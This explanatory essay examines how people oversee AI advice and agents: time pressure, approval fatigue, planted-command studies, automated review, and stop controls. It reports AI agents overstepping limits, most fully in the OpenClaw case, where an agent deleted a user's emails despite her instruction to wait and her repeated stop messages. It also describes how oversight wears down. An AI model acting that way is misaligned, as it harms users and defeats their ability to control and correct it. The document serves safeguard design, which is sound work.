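Time pressure makes people worse at spotting deception even when no AI is involved. In *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019), 224 people judged whether emails were legitimate, and those asked to respond more quickly made more mistakes.

The effect of time pressure is less clear when people have AI advice on the screen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and considerably off for the rest.

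A judgment counted as correct if it put the figure on the right side of 25%, the minimum a laboratory needs for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone became wrong after faulty advice. Exactly half of these cases occurred under the countdown, so the time limit didn't make them more frequent.

The denominator of the 7% includes images on which the AI was right, so the figure isn't the share of wrong advice that experts followed and can't be compared with the error rates of Skitka's students. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so in a few of the 38 reversals, experts may simply have disagreed with their own judgment from two weeks earlier.

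The countdown made experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Suppose an expert alone would estimate 20% and the AI estimates 40%. Her final estimate would be 29.6% with reliance of 0.48 and 30.8% with 0.54. Both are above the 25% cutoff, so the countdown changes her estimate but not her verdict. The added reliance would change her verdict only if the AI's estimate were between about 29.3% and 30.4%. A small increase in reliance can therefore leave the number of wrong verdicts unchanged, particularly with only 28 experts.

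When faulty advice overturned a correct judgment, the average error was 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes these errors more severe, and suggest that greater reliance is the reason. The rise in reliance looks too small to explain the difference, because giving the advice 0.06 more weight can move an estimate by at most six points, and the average error grew by more than eight. Reliance may have risen more in these cases than it did overall. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could also be chance.

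Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

### Emergency clinicians who decide before the advice arrives

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 clinicians from emergency medicine, surgery and critical care. Each heard twelve reports about simulated injured patients and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A countdown gave them until 30 seconds after the report ended. Some cases came with no AI, some with an AI display that summarised the findings, and some with the display plus recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

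The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and recommendations as with no AI. The display alone brought no clear improvement. The experiment can't show how the countdown affected decisions, because every case had one, but it shows that imperfect advice can help people who have to decide quickly.

The timing of the answers is more informative than the average, because clinicians often chose an answer while the report was still playing, and the recommendations appeared only at the end. A wrong recommendation accompanied 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the clinician had already moved on to the next case before it appeared. Another 34 ended in the wrong answer, but in 26 of those the clinician had chosen it before seeing the recommendation. The wrong advice could therefore have misled the clinician in at most eight decisions.

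Sticking to a wrong answer was the more common failure. Clinicians saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions. In 51 of them, they kept a wrong answer they had chosen before seeing it, and in only 15 did they switch from wrong to right. It is also doubtful that the recommendations produced the whole improvement, because the answers clinicians chose beforehand were already right 64% of the time, compared with 56% in the cases without AI.

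### Whether the advice comes before or after a first judgment

Experiments disagree about the effect of time partly because some show people the AI's advice before they decide and others show it afterward. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier studies. In one, by Rastogi and others, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and others, participants made a decision before seeing the advice, and more time made them more willing to change their minds and accept it.

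Both results fit anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer and adjust too little. Because adjusting takes time, a hurried person stays close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The clinicians who ignored correct recommendations fit this pattern, though their experiment had no unhurried group for comparison. The pathologists also fit it, though less obviously. Each had first judged the images alone, but that was two weeks earlier, and in the second round the AI's estimate was on the screen from the start.

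In the puzzle experiment, timers raised agreement with faulty advice by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice first, but by only 8 when they saw it after giving an initial answer. If anchoring were the only effect, timers would have lowered agreement in the second case. Swaroop and colleagues note that their timers hurried both the first answer and the reconsideration, and a hasty first answer may be easier to give up. In Cao's study, giving people less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, while giving them less time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

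In a security alert, the manager reads the assistant's advice to "disconnect now" before she has opened any logs. Because she sees the advice first, time pressure should make her more likely to follow it.

People's opinion of the adviser also matters. In *Under Pressure* (2025), a master's thesis, van Rossum had 74 people judge patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, participants tended to discount the less accurate AI's advice. Under time pressure they discounted it less, but their reliance on the more accurate AI didn't increase. Whether this hurt them depends on how well they could judge the patterns alone, because advice that is right 60% of the time can still be worth following.

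The evidence is less settled than some papers suggest. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools robust, and uses that link to validate a new measure of reliance by giving programmers either one hour or four for a coding task. Because this validation assumes the effect, it can't serve as independent proof of it. Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings as mixed, and mention work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. The studies also measure different outcomes, including agreement with faulty advice, the weight given to an estimate and the number of correct judgments overturned, which can move in different directions in the same group of people.

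### When following the advice is rational

Relying more on an AI under time pressure is often sensible, because hurry harms people's judgment more than the AI's. In the puzzle experiment, people working without AI scored 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them, while the AI's score stayed at 0.70. Copying every recommendation would therefore have improved on working alone by 0.04 without timers and by 0.19 with them.

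With timers and the advice shown first, participants scored 0.74, more than either the AI or unaided people. They earned about 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.6 for people who had the same advice and no timers. In an emergency room with a queue of patients, that speed could justify a loss of 0.03 per decision. The pathologists also did better with AI and a countdown. Their average error was 12.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone and unhurried.

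However, a single mistake can be unacceptable even when the average result is good. The puzzle solvers' agreement with faulty advice rose by 18 percentage points, and about 40% of the advice was faulty, so they accepted roughly seven more faulty recommendations in every hundred puzzles. A bad prescription for an imaginary alien loses at most a point. If one of the seven were an order to wipe a server with no backup, the speed wouldn't be worth the loss.

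People also differ in how they use AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two halves by how often they agreed with faulty advice. Under time pressure, the half that agreed less often scored higher than both the AI alone and unaided people. The other half scored higher than unaided people, but not measurably higher than the AI alone. Participants' behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the rest of the session, but personality test results were only weakly related to it.

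The argument for deferring to the assistant also depends on the deadline being real. If the intruder will finish copying the cards in two minutes, the manager has only that long to form her own judgment, and the assistant's may well be better. If somebody added the two-minute countdown to the alert for effect, she could have taken ten minutes to form her own judgment and still had the assistant's to consider. It is worth a few seconds to find out what happens when the timer reaches zero.

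### Higher stakes

Urgent alerts usually include a warning that a lot is at stake, which can affect people even when they have no time limit. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people examine pictures of imaginary creatures for a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. One group was told the disease was mild and could lose a small bonus. The other group was told it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and could lose a bonus three times as large.

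Johnson expected people with more at stake to be more careful. They took longer over each picture but were no more accurate, and they followed the AI's wrong diagnoses more often. When participants had been right on their own and the AI then disagreed, the typical person kept the correct answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group, although chance could just about explain that difference.

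Taking longer over a picture helped participants keep a correct answer only when little was at stake. In the low-stakes group, a sizeable increase in time was associated with roughly triple the odds of keeping it. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates put the benefit at almost exactly zero. These figures suggest only that extra time stopped helping, although the abstract describes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. Participants also chose how long to spend, and they may have spent longest on the pictures that confused them most.

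Participants in the high-stakes group who always followed the AI would have lost their entire bonus, because the AI was right 70% of the time and the bonus was lost if accuracy fell to 75%. Participants could have noticed how often the AI was wrong, because the practice round showed them the correct diagnoses and the AI misjudged six of its 20 pictures. Johnson suggests that people who found the pictures hard to judge may have wanted to share the responsibility. If so, a manager who reads that thousands of customers' card details are at risk may study the logs for longer and still do what the assistant recommends.

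## Why do people approve wrong actions even when they have time to check?

Hurry explains only some wrong approvals, because Johnson's participants chose how long to look at each picture and still followed wrong diagnoses. People with enough time may not use it to check, or they may look directly at an error and do nothing about it.

### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose the retailer also employs a developer who maintains its website with a coding agent. The agent sends her 200 approval prompts a day, and one in a thousand is for a harmful command, so she sees about one of those a week. If checking a prompt properly takes 30 seconds and approving it unchecked takes a second, she would spend more than eight hours a week checking to find one harmful command.

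Refusing an AI agent's request to run a command takes effort. The agent stops, and the user has to work out what it was trying to do and suggest another way. If the command was harmless, she has delayed her own work for nothing. If one command in a thousand is harmful, approving without reading has the same result as careful checking the other 999 times. She therefore gets no sign that she has stopped checking, and by the time the harmful command arrives, she is clicking "approve" as soon as the box appears.

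People who are often asked to approve actions can start approving them automatically, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files, and users accepted 93% of the prompts. Many users also bypass the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, also describes users who respond to frequent prompts by approving everything automatically.

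More approval prompts can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the safest number to send is fewer than all of them. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, two of them harmful. A developer who has to approve all 500 and catches 5% of the harmful ones stops one every ten days. Now suppose a filter sends her only the 20 riskiest actions. The filter misses a fifth of the harmful ones, but she reads the 20 properly and catches half of the harmful ones that reach her, so she stops eight every ten days.

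### The planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people review such prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything harmful.

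Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, where a separate AI model reviews each action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Its block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the testers' failures, because about 83% of them approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about files that weren't theirs. A developer who could lose a month of her own work might read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the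 start.

The company had an interest in the result. It published the study in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most of its plans, where it also advertised that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The announcement gives no figure from the study for how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused, which a detection rate doesn't measure. These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but the 13.6% detection rate would have to be very distorted for the true rate to be acceptable in a safeguard.

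### Rare errors and expected ones

People catch far more wrong actions when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Over some 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of them.

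*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as buying things, sending messages and deleting files. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

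| Study | How common the bad actions were | What people knew beforehand | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Nothing about the planted command | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | They had judged eight example actions | About 60% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | They were looking for threats | About 66% |

The people and the actions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expectation. But lack of time can't explain the difference, because the players who caught the most wrong actions were the ones under time pressure.

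They also refused many harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked an ordinary command that deletes old build files. A developer this vigilant at work would interrupt her agent all day, and she would probably soon start approving more.

Even a wary player can miss a threat if the prompt doesn't contain the relevant information. The threat players missed most often was a command to run a script called "analyze", which 64.7% approved. The prompt gave only the script's name, so spending more time on the prompt alone would not have revealed the threat. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script also sent data to an outside server.

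### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. People may review plans more closely because a plan is in ordinary language, it arrives before any work has started, and the user knows what she wanted. But plans may also need changing more often. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, whereas she has few reasons to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

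We can't tell from the rejection rate alone how well users catch wrong requests. In the notation of the pause rule, the rate equals pd + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of requests that are wrong, d is the share of wrong requests that users catch, and f is the chance that they reject a good one. If we set f to zero for simplicity, a 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of requests are wrong and users catch them all, or that 20% are wrong and users catch only 15% of those.

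If users caught faults in plans only as often as testers caught the planted command, 13.6% of the time, they would reject at most 13.6% of plans even if every plan were faulty. They reject more than that, so they must be reading plans more closely than the testers read commands, unless they reject many plans that they have no real objection to. That still doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. To compare the two kinds of review, an experimenter could put the same harmful step, such as deleting the only backup, into a plan for some people and into a single prompt for others.

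An agent can also depart from a good plan after someone approves it, and a person who reviewed only the plan wouldn't see that happen. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

### Looking at the error and leaving it

Some drivers in a Volvo study on a Swedish test track failed to act despite having clear instructions and watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car that seemed to drive itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary car, and the test car didn't brake. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

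Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined the same drivers more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. All had received information about the system's limits, with examples such as objects in the lane, and most had classroom training. Requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Afterward, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

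These drivers had little time. The object was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact. Most drivers still avoided it. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust afterward, and those who had just hit something may have reported high trust to explain the crash. A closed track with two researchers in the back seat may also have felt safer than a road. Even so, half an hour of faultless automated driving seems to have influenced drivers more than the instructions did. A developer whose agent has behaved well all morning could likewise assume that it has a reason for a harmful command.

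*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The researchers preregistered it, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the correct grade was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made the 5 too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

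When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points away from the correct grade on average. Those who thought an AI had given it ended up 22% further away after adjusting for differences between the teachers, or about 14% further away without the adjustment. When the grade was too generous, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

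The AI label accounted for the smaller part of the teachers' error. A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Even when that grade came from a colleague, the average teacher was off by almost half that much. With the generous grade, the error was nearer two thirds. The teachers seem to have anchored on the first grade they saw, whoever gave it, though an AI's harsh grade influenced them slightly more than a colleague's.

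Teachers accepted an AI's harsh grading mistakes even though they said they distrusted AI. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust didn't make teachers more vigilant. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seemed more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether it was harsh or generous. It is therefore unclear why teachers accepted the harsh mistakes.

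### Giving up on "I don't know"

The manager with the payment alert could also admit that she can't tell whether the attack is real, and wake her colleague. AI advice may make people less likely to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in July 2026 in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

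In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The remaining experiments tested whether money would help. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the result without payment and then with it.

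| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| AI on request, reminder at each question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| AI answer always shown, reminder at each question | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Payment restored some accuracy among people with AI, and those who could choose whether to consult it did so less often. But people with AI still gave far fewer correct answers than people without it, and they hardly ever declined. Payment didn't clearly reduce their confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 without payment and 74 with it, compared with 30 and 38 for people without AI.

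In the first payment experiment, paid participants with AI answered 17% of questions correctly, declined to answer 2% and got 81% wrong. That comes to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions, while a person who typed "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has good reason to stop saying "I don't know" once she can ask one. The drop in correct answers, from 27.5% to 9.2% without payment, is harder to excuse, because some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right by themselves. Nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right, or when a mistake would cost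 them much more than ten cents.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The habit of approving also forms over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. A simpler comparison of the first and second halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

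Reviewers may have begun approving more of the agents' code because they became careless or because the code improved. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, mainly because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if they found fewer faults. Over the same months, approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects. This counts against a general loss of standards, but it is also what one would expect if the agents' code was getting better, and all four of the main agents received updates that year. Researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers let through to tell these explanations apart.

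Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. As the agent does more of the work, the person gets less practice at it and loses track of what is going on. She then approves actions based on superficial signs, such as a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests. If the agent's developer treats her approvals as evidence of success and trains the next version on them, that version may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which people would check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever training rewards approval rather than a correct action that someone has examined.

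The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. For AI agents, the evidence supports only some steps of the argument. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that AI that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time. When the AI later made mistakes, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious ones. Spatola adds that employers encourage this when they reward speed and penalize workers for questioning the system. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop.

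They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long task, and that agents change faster than people can learn their faults. The first part of this answer is convincing, but the second is less certain because an agent that changes quickly may also make fewer mistakes.

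### Should software do the routine approving?

If people approve almost everything, a company could let software review routine actions and have people review the rest. Anthropic's auto mode works this way. A fixed list allows harmless actions, such as reading a file. For riskier ones, a second AI model compares the action with what the user asked for and blocks it if it is dangerous and the user hasn't authorised it. The model doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so they can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to turn to the user.

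The planted commands are the best evidence for auto mode. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six of the 116 that it missed. That is about 5%, compared with the 13.6% of planted commands they caught overall. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired human is therefore a poor backup for the software, because the commands it misses seem to be hard for people as well.

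Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm. The percentages also don't measure how often each mode led to a flagged session.

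Auto mode did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. According to Anthropic, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't clearly authorise erasing its history. A user who is paying attention has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. In Yan's experiment, automated review blocked about 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than people blocked when they had to approve each action themselves. But those people had only 18 decisions to make, about familiar things such as money and messages, and bad actions came up often enough to keep them alert.

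In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant approvals but asks for more independent confirmation. He points to the 11% of planted commands that got through, and doubts that any such check could stop an agent from installing an outside software package containing hidden malicious code. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

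The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Mitchell and colleagues want software to check whatever requires no judgment, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft took a similar position, telling a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. At the retailer, software could approve the website agent's routine commands, while the manager would still decide whether to disconnect the payment system.

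Replacing most approvals doesn't guarantee that people will be careful with those that remain. Yan also tested a group who set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Bainbridge's problem also applies here, because a manager who sees one serious request a month gets little practice at judging such requests.

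A company can find out whether its remaining reviewers are still checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real requests and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. The retailer could occasionally send its manager a harmless false alarm whose logs plainly show the nightly backup, and record whether she opens the logs.

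## What must a stop control do, and how do stop controls fail?

When a wrong action gets past review, a person may still be able to stop it while it is running. Suppose the retailer's manager approves disconnecting the payment system and a minute later sees in the logs that the "attack" is the nightly backup. The assistant is already closing the links to the card processor. She must complete several steps to stop it in time, and a failure at any one can make the others useless.

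### From noticing to a safe state

She noticed the mistake because she happened to be reading the logs. Someone who isn't reading them has to rely on what the system displays, and many agents display little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that 10 gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions.

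Next she has to decide to stop it, which is harder if the control affects more than the faulty action. On some of the business platforms in the index, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the retailer's stop control also shut down the agents that answer customers and screen orders for fraud, the manager might hesitate while the disconnection continued.

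The user then has to reach the control. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), although these agents can run on their own. These four may have undocumented controls, but a user in a hurry is unlikely to find them.

A stop signal has to reach the system, and the system has to halt when it does. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, the documentation for software that drives small positioning motors, describes a stop command that arrives promptly because it skips the queue of waiting commands. But if the motor has already begun a move to a set position, it completes the move anyway. Similarly, if an AI agent has started a long script, halting the agent doesn't necessarily halt the script.

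Finally, the manager has to make the partial work safe by either finishing the disconnection or reversing it, and she needs to know which. Otherwise, the shop may go on charging cards for orders it no longer records.

### The inbox that Summer Yue could not protect from her phone

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started clearing the inbox without her approval.

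Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. She later said she killed all the processes on the machine, in an exchange reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

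TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The agent's message afterwards gave the total as "hundreds", including both archived and trashed emails, so some may never have left the director's account.

Yue was watching the agent and decided to stop it within about a minute of her first question. Her messages reached the chat, but nothing in the software treated them as a command to halt. According to a reply that PC Gamer quotes, the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that several commenters told her the same. She had sent three variations but never the word by itself. PC Gamer found this strange enough to wonder whether the incident was real.

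The project's response makes her account more believable. Within days of her post, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, and accepted exclamation marks after them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her commands as phrases that abort a run.

A longer list of phrases is a weak fix, though, because the software still requires the whole message to match a listed phrase, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't one. By default, it would pass that message to the model as guidance for the task in progress. According to OpenClaw, such guidance doesn't abort a tool that is already running, although users can switch to a mode in which any new message interrupts the run. For ending a background process the agent has left running, the help page's instructions are to ask the agent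 to kill it, which is a poor method when the agent itself has gone wrong.

### Did compression delete the instruction?

Yue blamed the unauthorised deletions on compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. This happens when the conversation approaches the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said her original instruction was lost in the process.

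In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent by giving it an inbox, asking it to suggest deletions and instructing it not to act until told. After compaction, they sent it a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterward.

The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries dropped the instruction (37%). The sessions amount to fewer than 100 independent trials because they came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different messages. The difference is still large and fits Yue's explanation.

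It doesn't prove that compaction caused Yue's case. She had also tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which she said she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. When she later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, its answer began "Yes, I remember." That answer is little evidence either way, because her question had just restated the instruction. The saved session would be better evidence. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk along with the summary, so anyone with access to both could check whether the summary omitted her instruction.

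Compaction also explains only how the deletions began. Yue sent her commands to stop after the agent had started deleting, and compaction leaves recent messages intact. The screenshots don't show whether those commands were waiting in a queue or the model received them and kept deleting.

Other tests suggest that this kind of loss is common. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average, across several summarising methods and kinds of conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In its benchmark tests, compaction barely changed the scores of models with large context windows. A developer who judges an agent by whether it finishes the task could therefore miss the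 problem.

Some methods help keep instructions from being lost when a conversation is summarized. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each constraint into a separate list and attached the list to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints. After compaction, Claude Code reloads most of the material it loaded at the start of the session, according to Anthropic's *Context window*, so a rule in a startup file is safer than one typed into the chat.

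But a model can break an instruction that is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. That failure rate might be tolerable for an instruction to write short replies, but it is far too high for one that protects the only copy of something.

### Controls that work without the model's cooperation

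A stop signal therefore needs its own channel. The program that runs the model should receive the signal and end the run, whatever the model is doing and whatever its summary contains. A button is better than a phrase because the user doesn't have to remember the right words and the software doesn't have to interpret them. The signal must also reach everything the agent has started, including scripts, scheduled jobs and other agents. The reply to Yue that PC Gamer quotes advised sending "stop" several times if several tasks were queued, which a frightened user is unlikely to think of.

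Limits on what the agent may do also have to sit outside the model. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a stored policy that is checked by the computer that would run the command. If the policy is stricter than the agent's own settings, the policy applies. Compaction can't remove a rule stored in the policy. But by May 2026 the default was to run every command without asking, so only users who had turned on the protection were covered. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, documents a more cautious default for its own agent tool, which runs read-only actions without asking and asks about everything else.

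The limit has to separate dangerous actions from safe ones. In Yue's screenshots, the agent searched her mail with a command-line program called gog. If the same program also trashed the emails, a rule that allowed gog would have allowed the deletions too. OpenClaw's rules can restrict the words that follow a program's name, so a user could permit searches and nothing else. Giving the agent a password or key that lets it read mail but not change it would be safer still, because the agent couldn't delete anything even if it found a way around the rule.

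The person also has to be able to reach the control from wherever she is likely to be. Yue had her phone with her, but the control that worked was in another room. The retailer's manager is at home at two in the morning, so she needs a control that works outside the office network and doesn't depend on the payment system the assistant is shutting down.

If a stop control is easy to reach, people without permission may be able to use it too. GitHub's *OpenClaw has an unauthorized sender bypass in its stop triggers* (2026) describes a flaw that let them do this with the stop phrases. Such a flaw would mostly be a nuisance in an email assistant, but an intruder could use it to halt a security assistant during an attack. The software has to check who is sending the stop signal without making the manager look for a password while the servers go down.

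After the agent halts, the person needs a record of what it did. Yue's agent reported that it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails, which doesn't help her find them. To restore them without also bringing back emails she had deleted herself years ago, she would need a list of each affected message and whether the agent trashed or archived it. The mail server or the program that executes the commands should write that list, because the model's description may be incomplete, especially after compaction.

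A record makes it possible to undo the damage only if the actions are reversible, which depends on choices made long before anyone presses stop. An email is easy to recover from a trash folder but may be impossible to recover once erased. The retailer could have its assistant switch the payment servers off but never wipe them, and save the settings before each change. It could also split the disconnection into stages that each leave the shop in a safe state. The first stage might stop new orders, and the second might finish the payments in progress. If the manager halted the assistant between those stages, no customer would pay for an order that didn't exist.

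### How many actions happen before the stop

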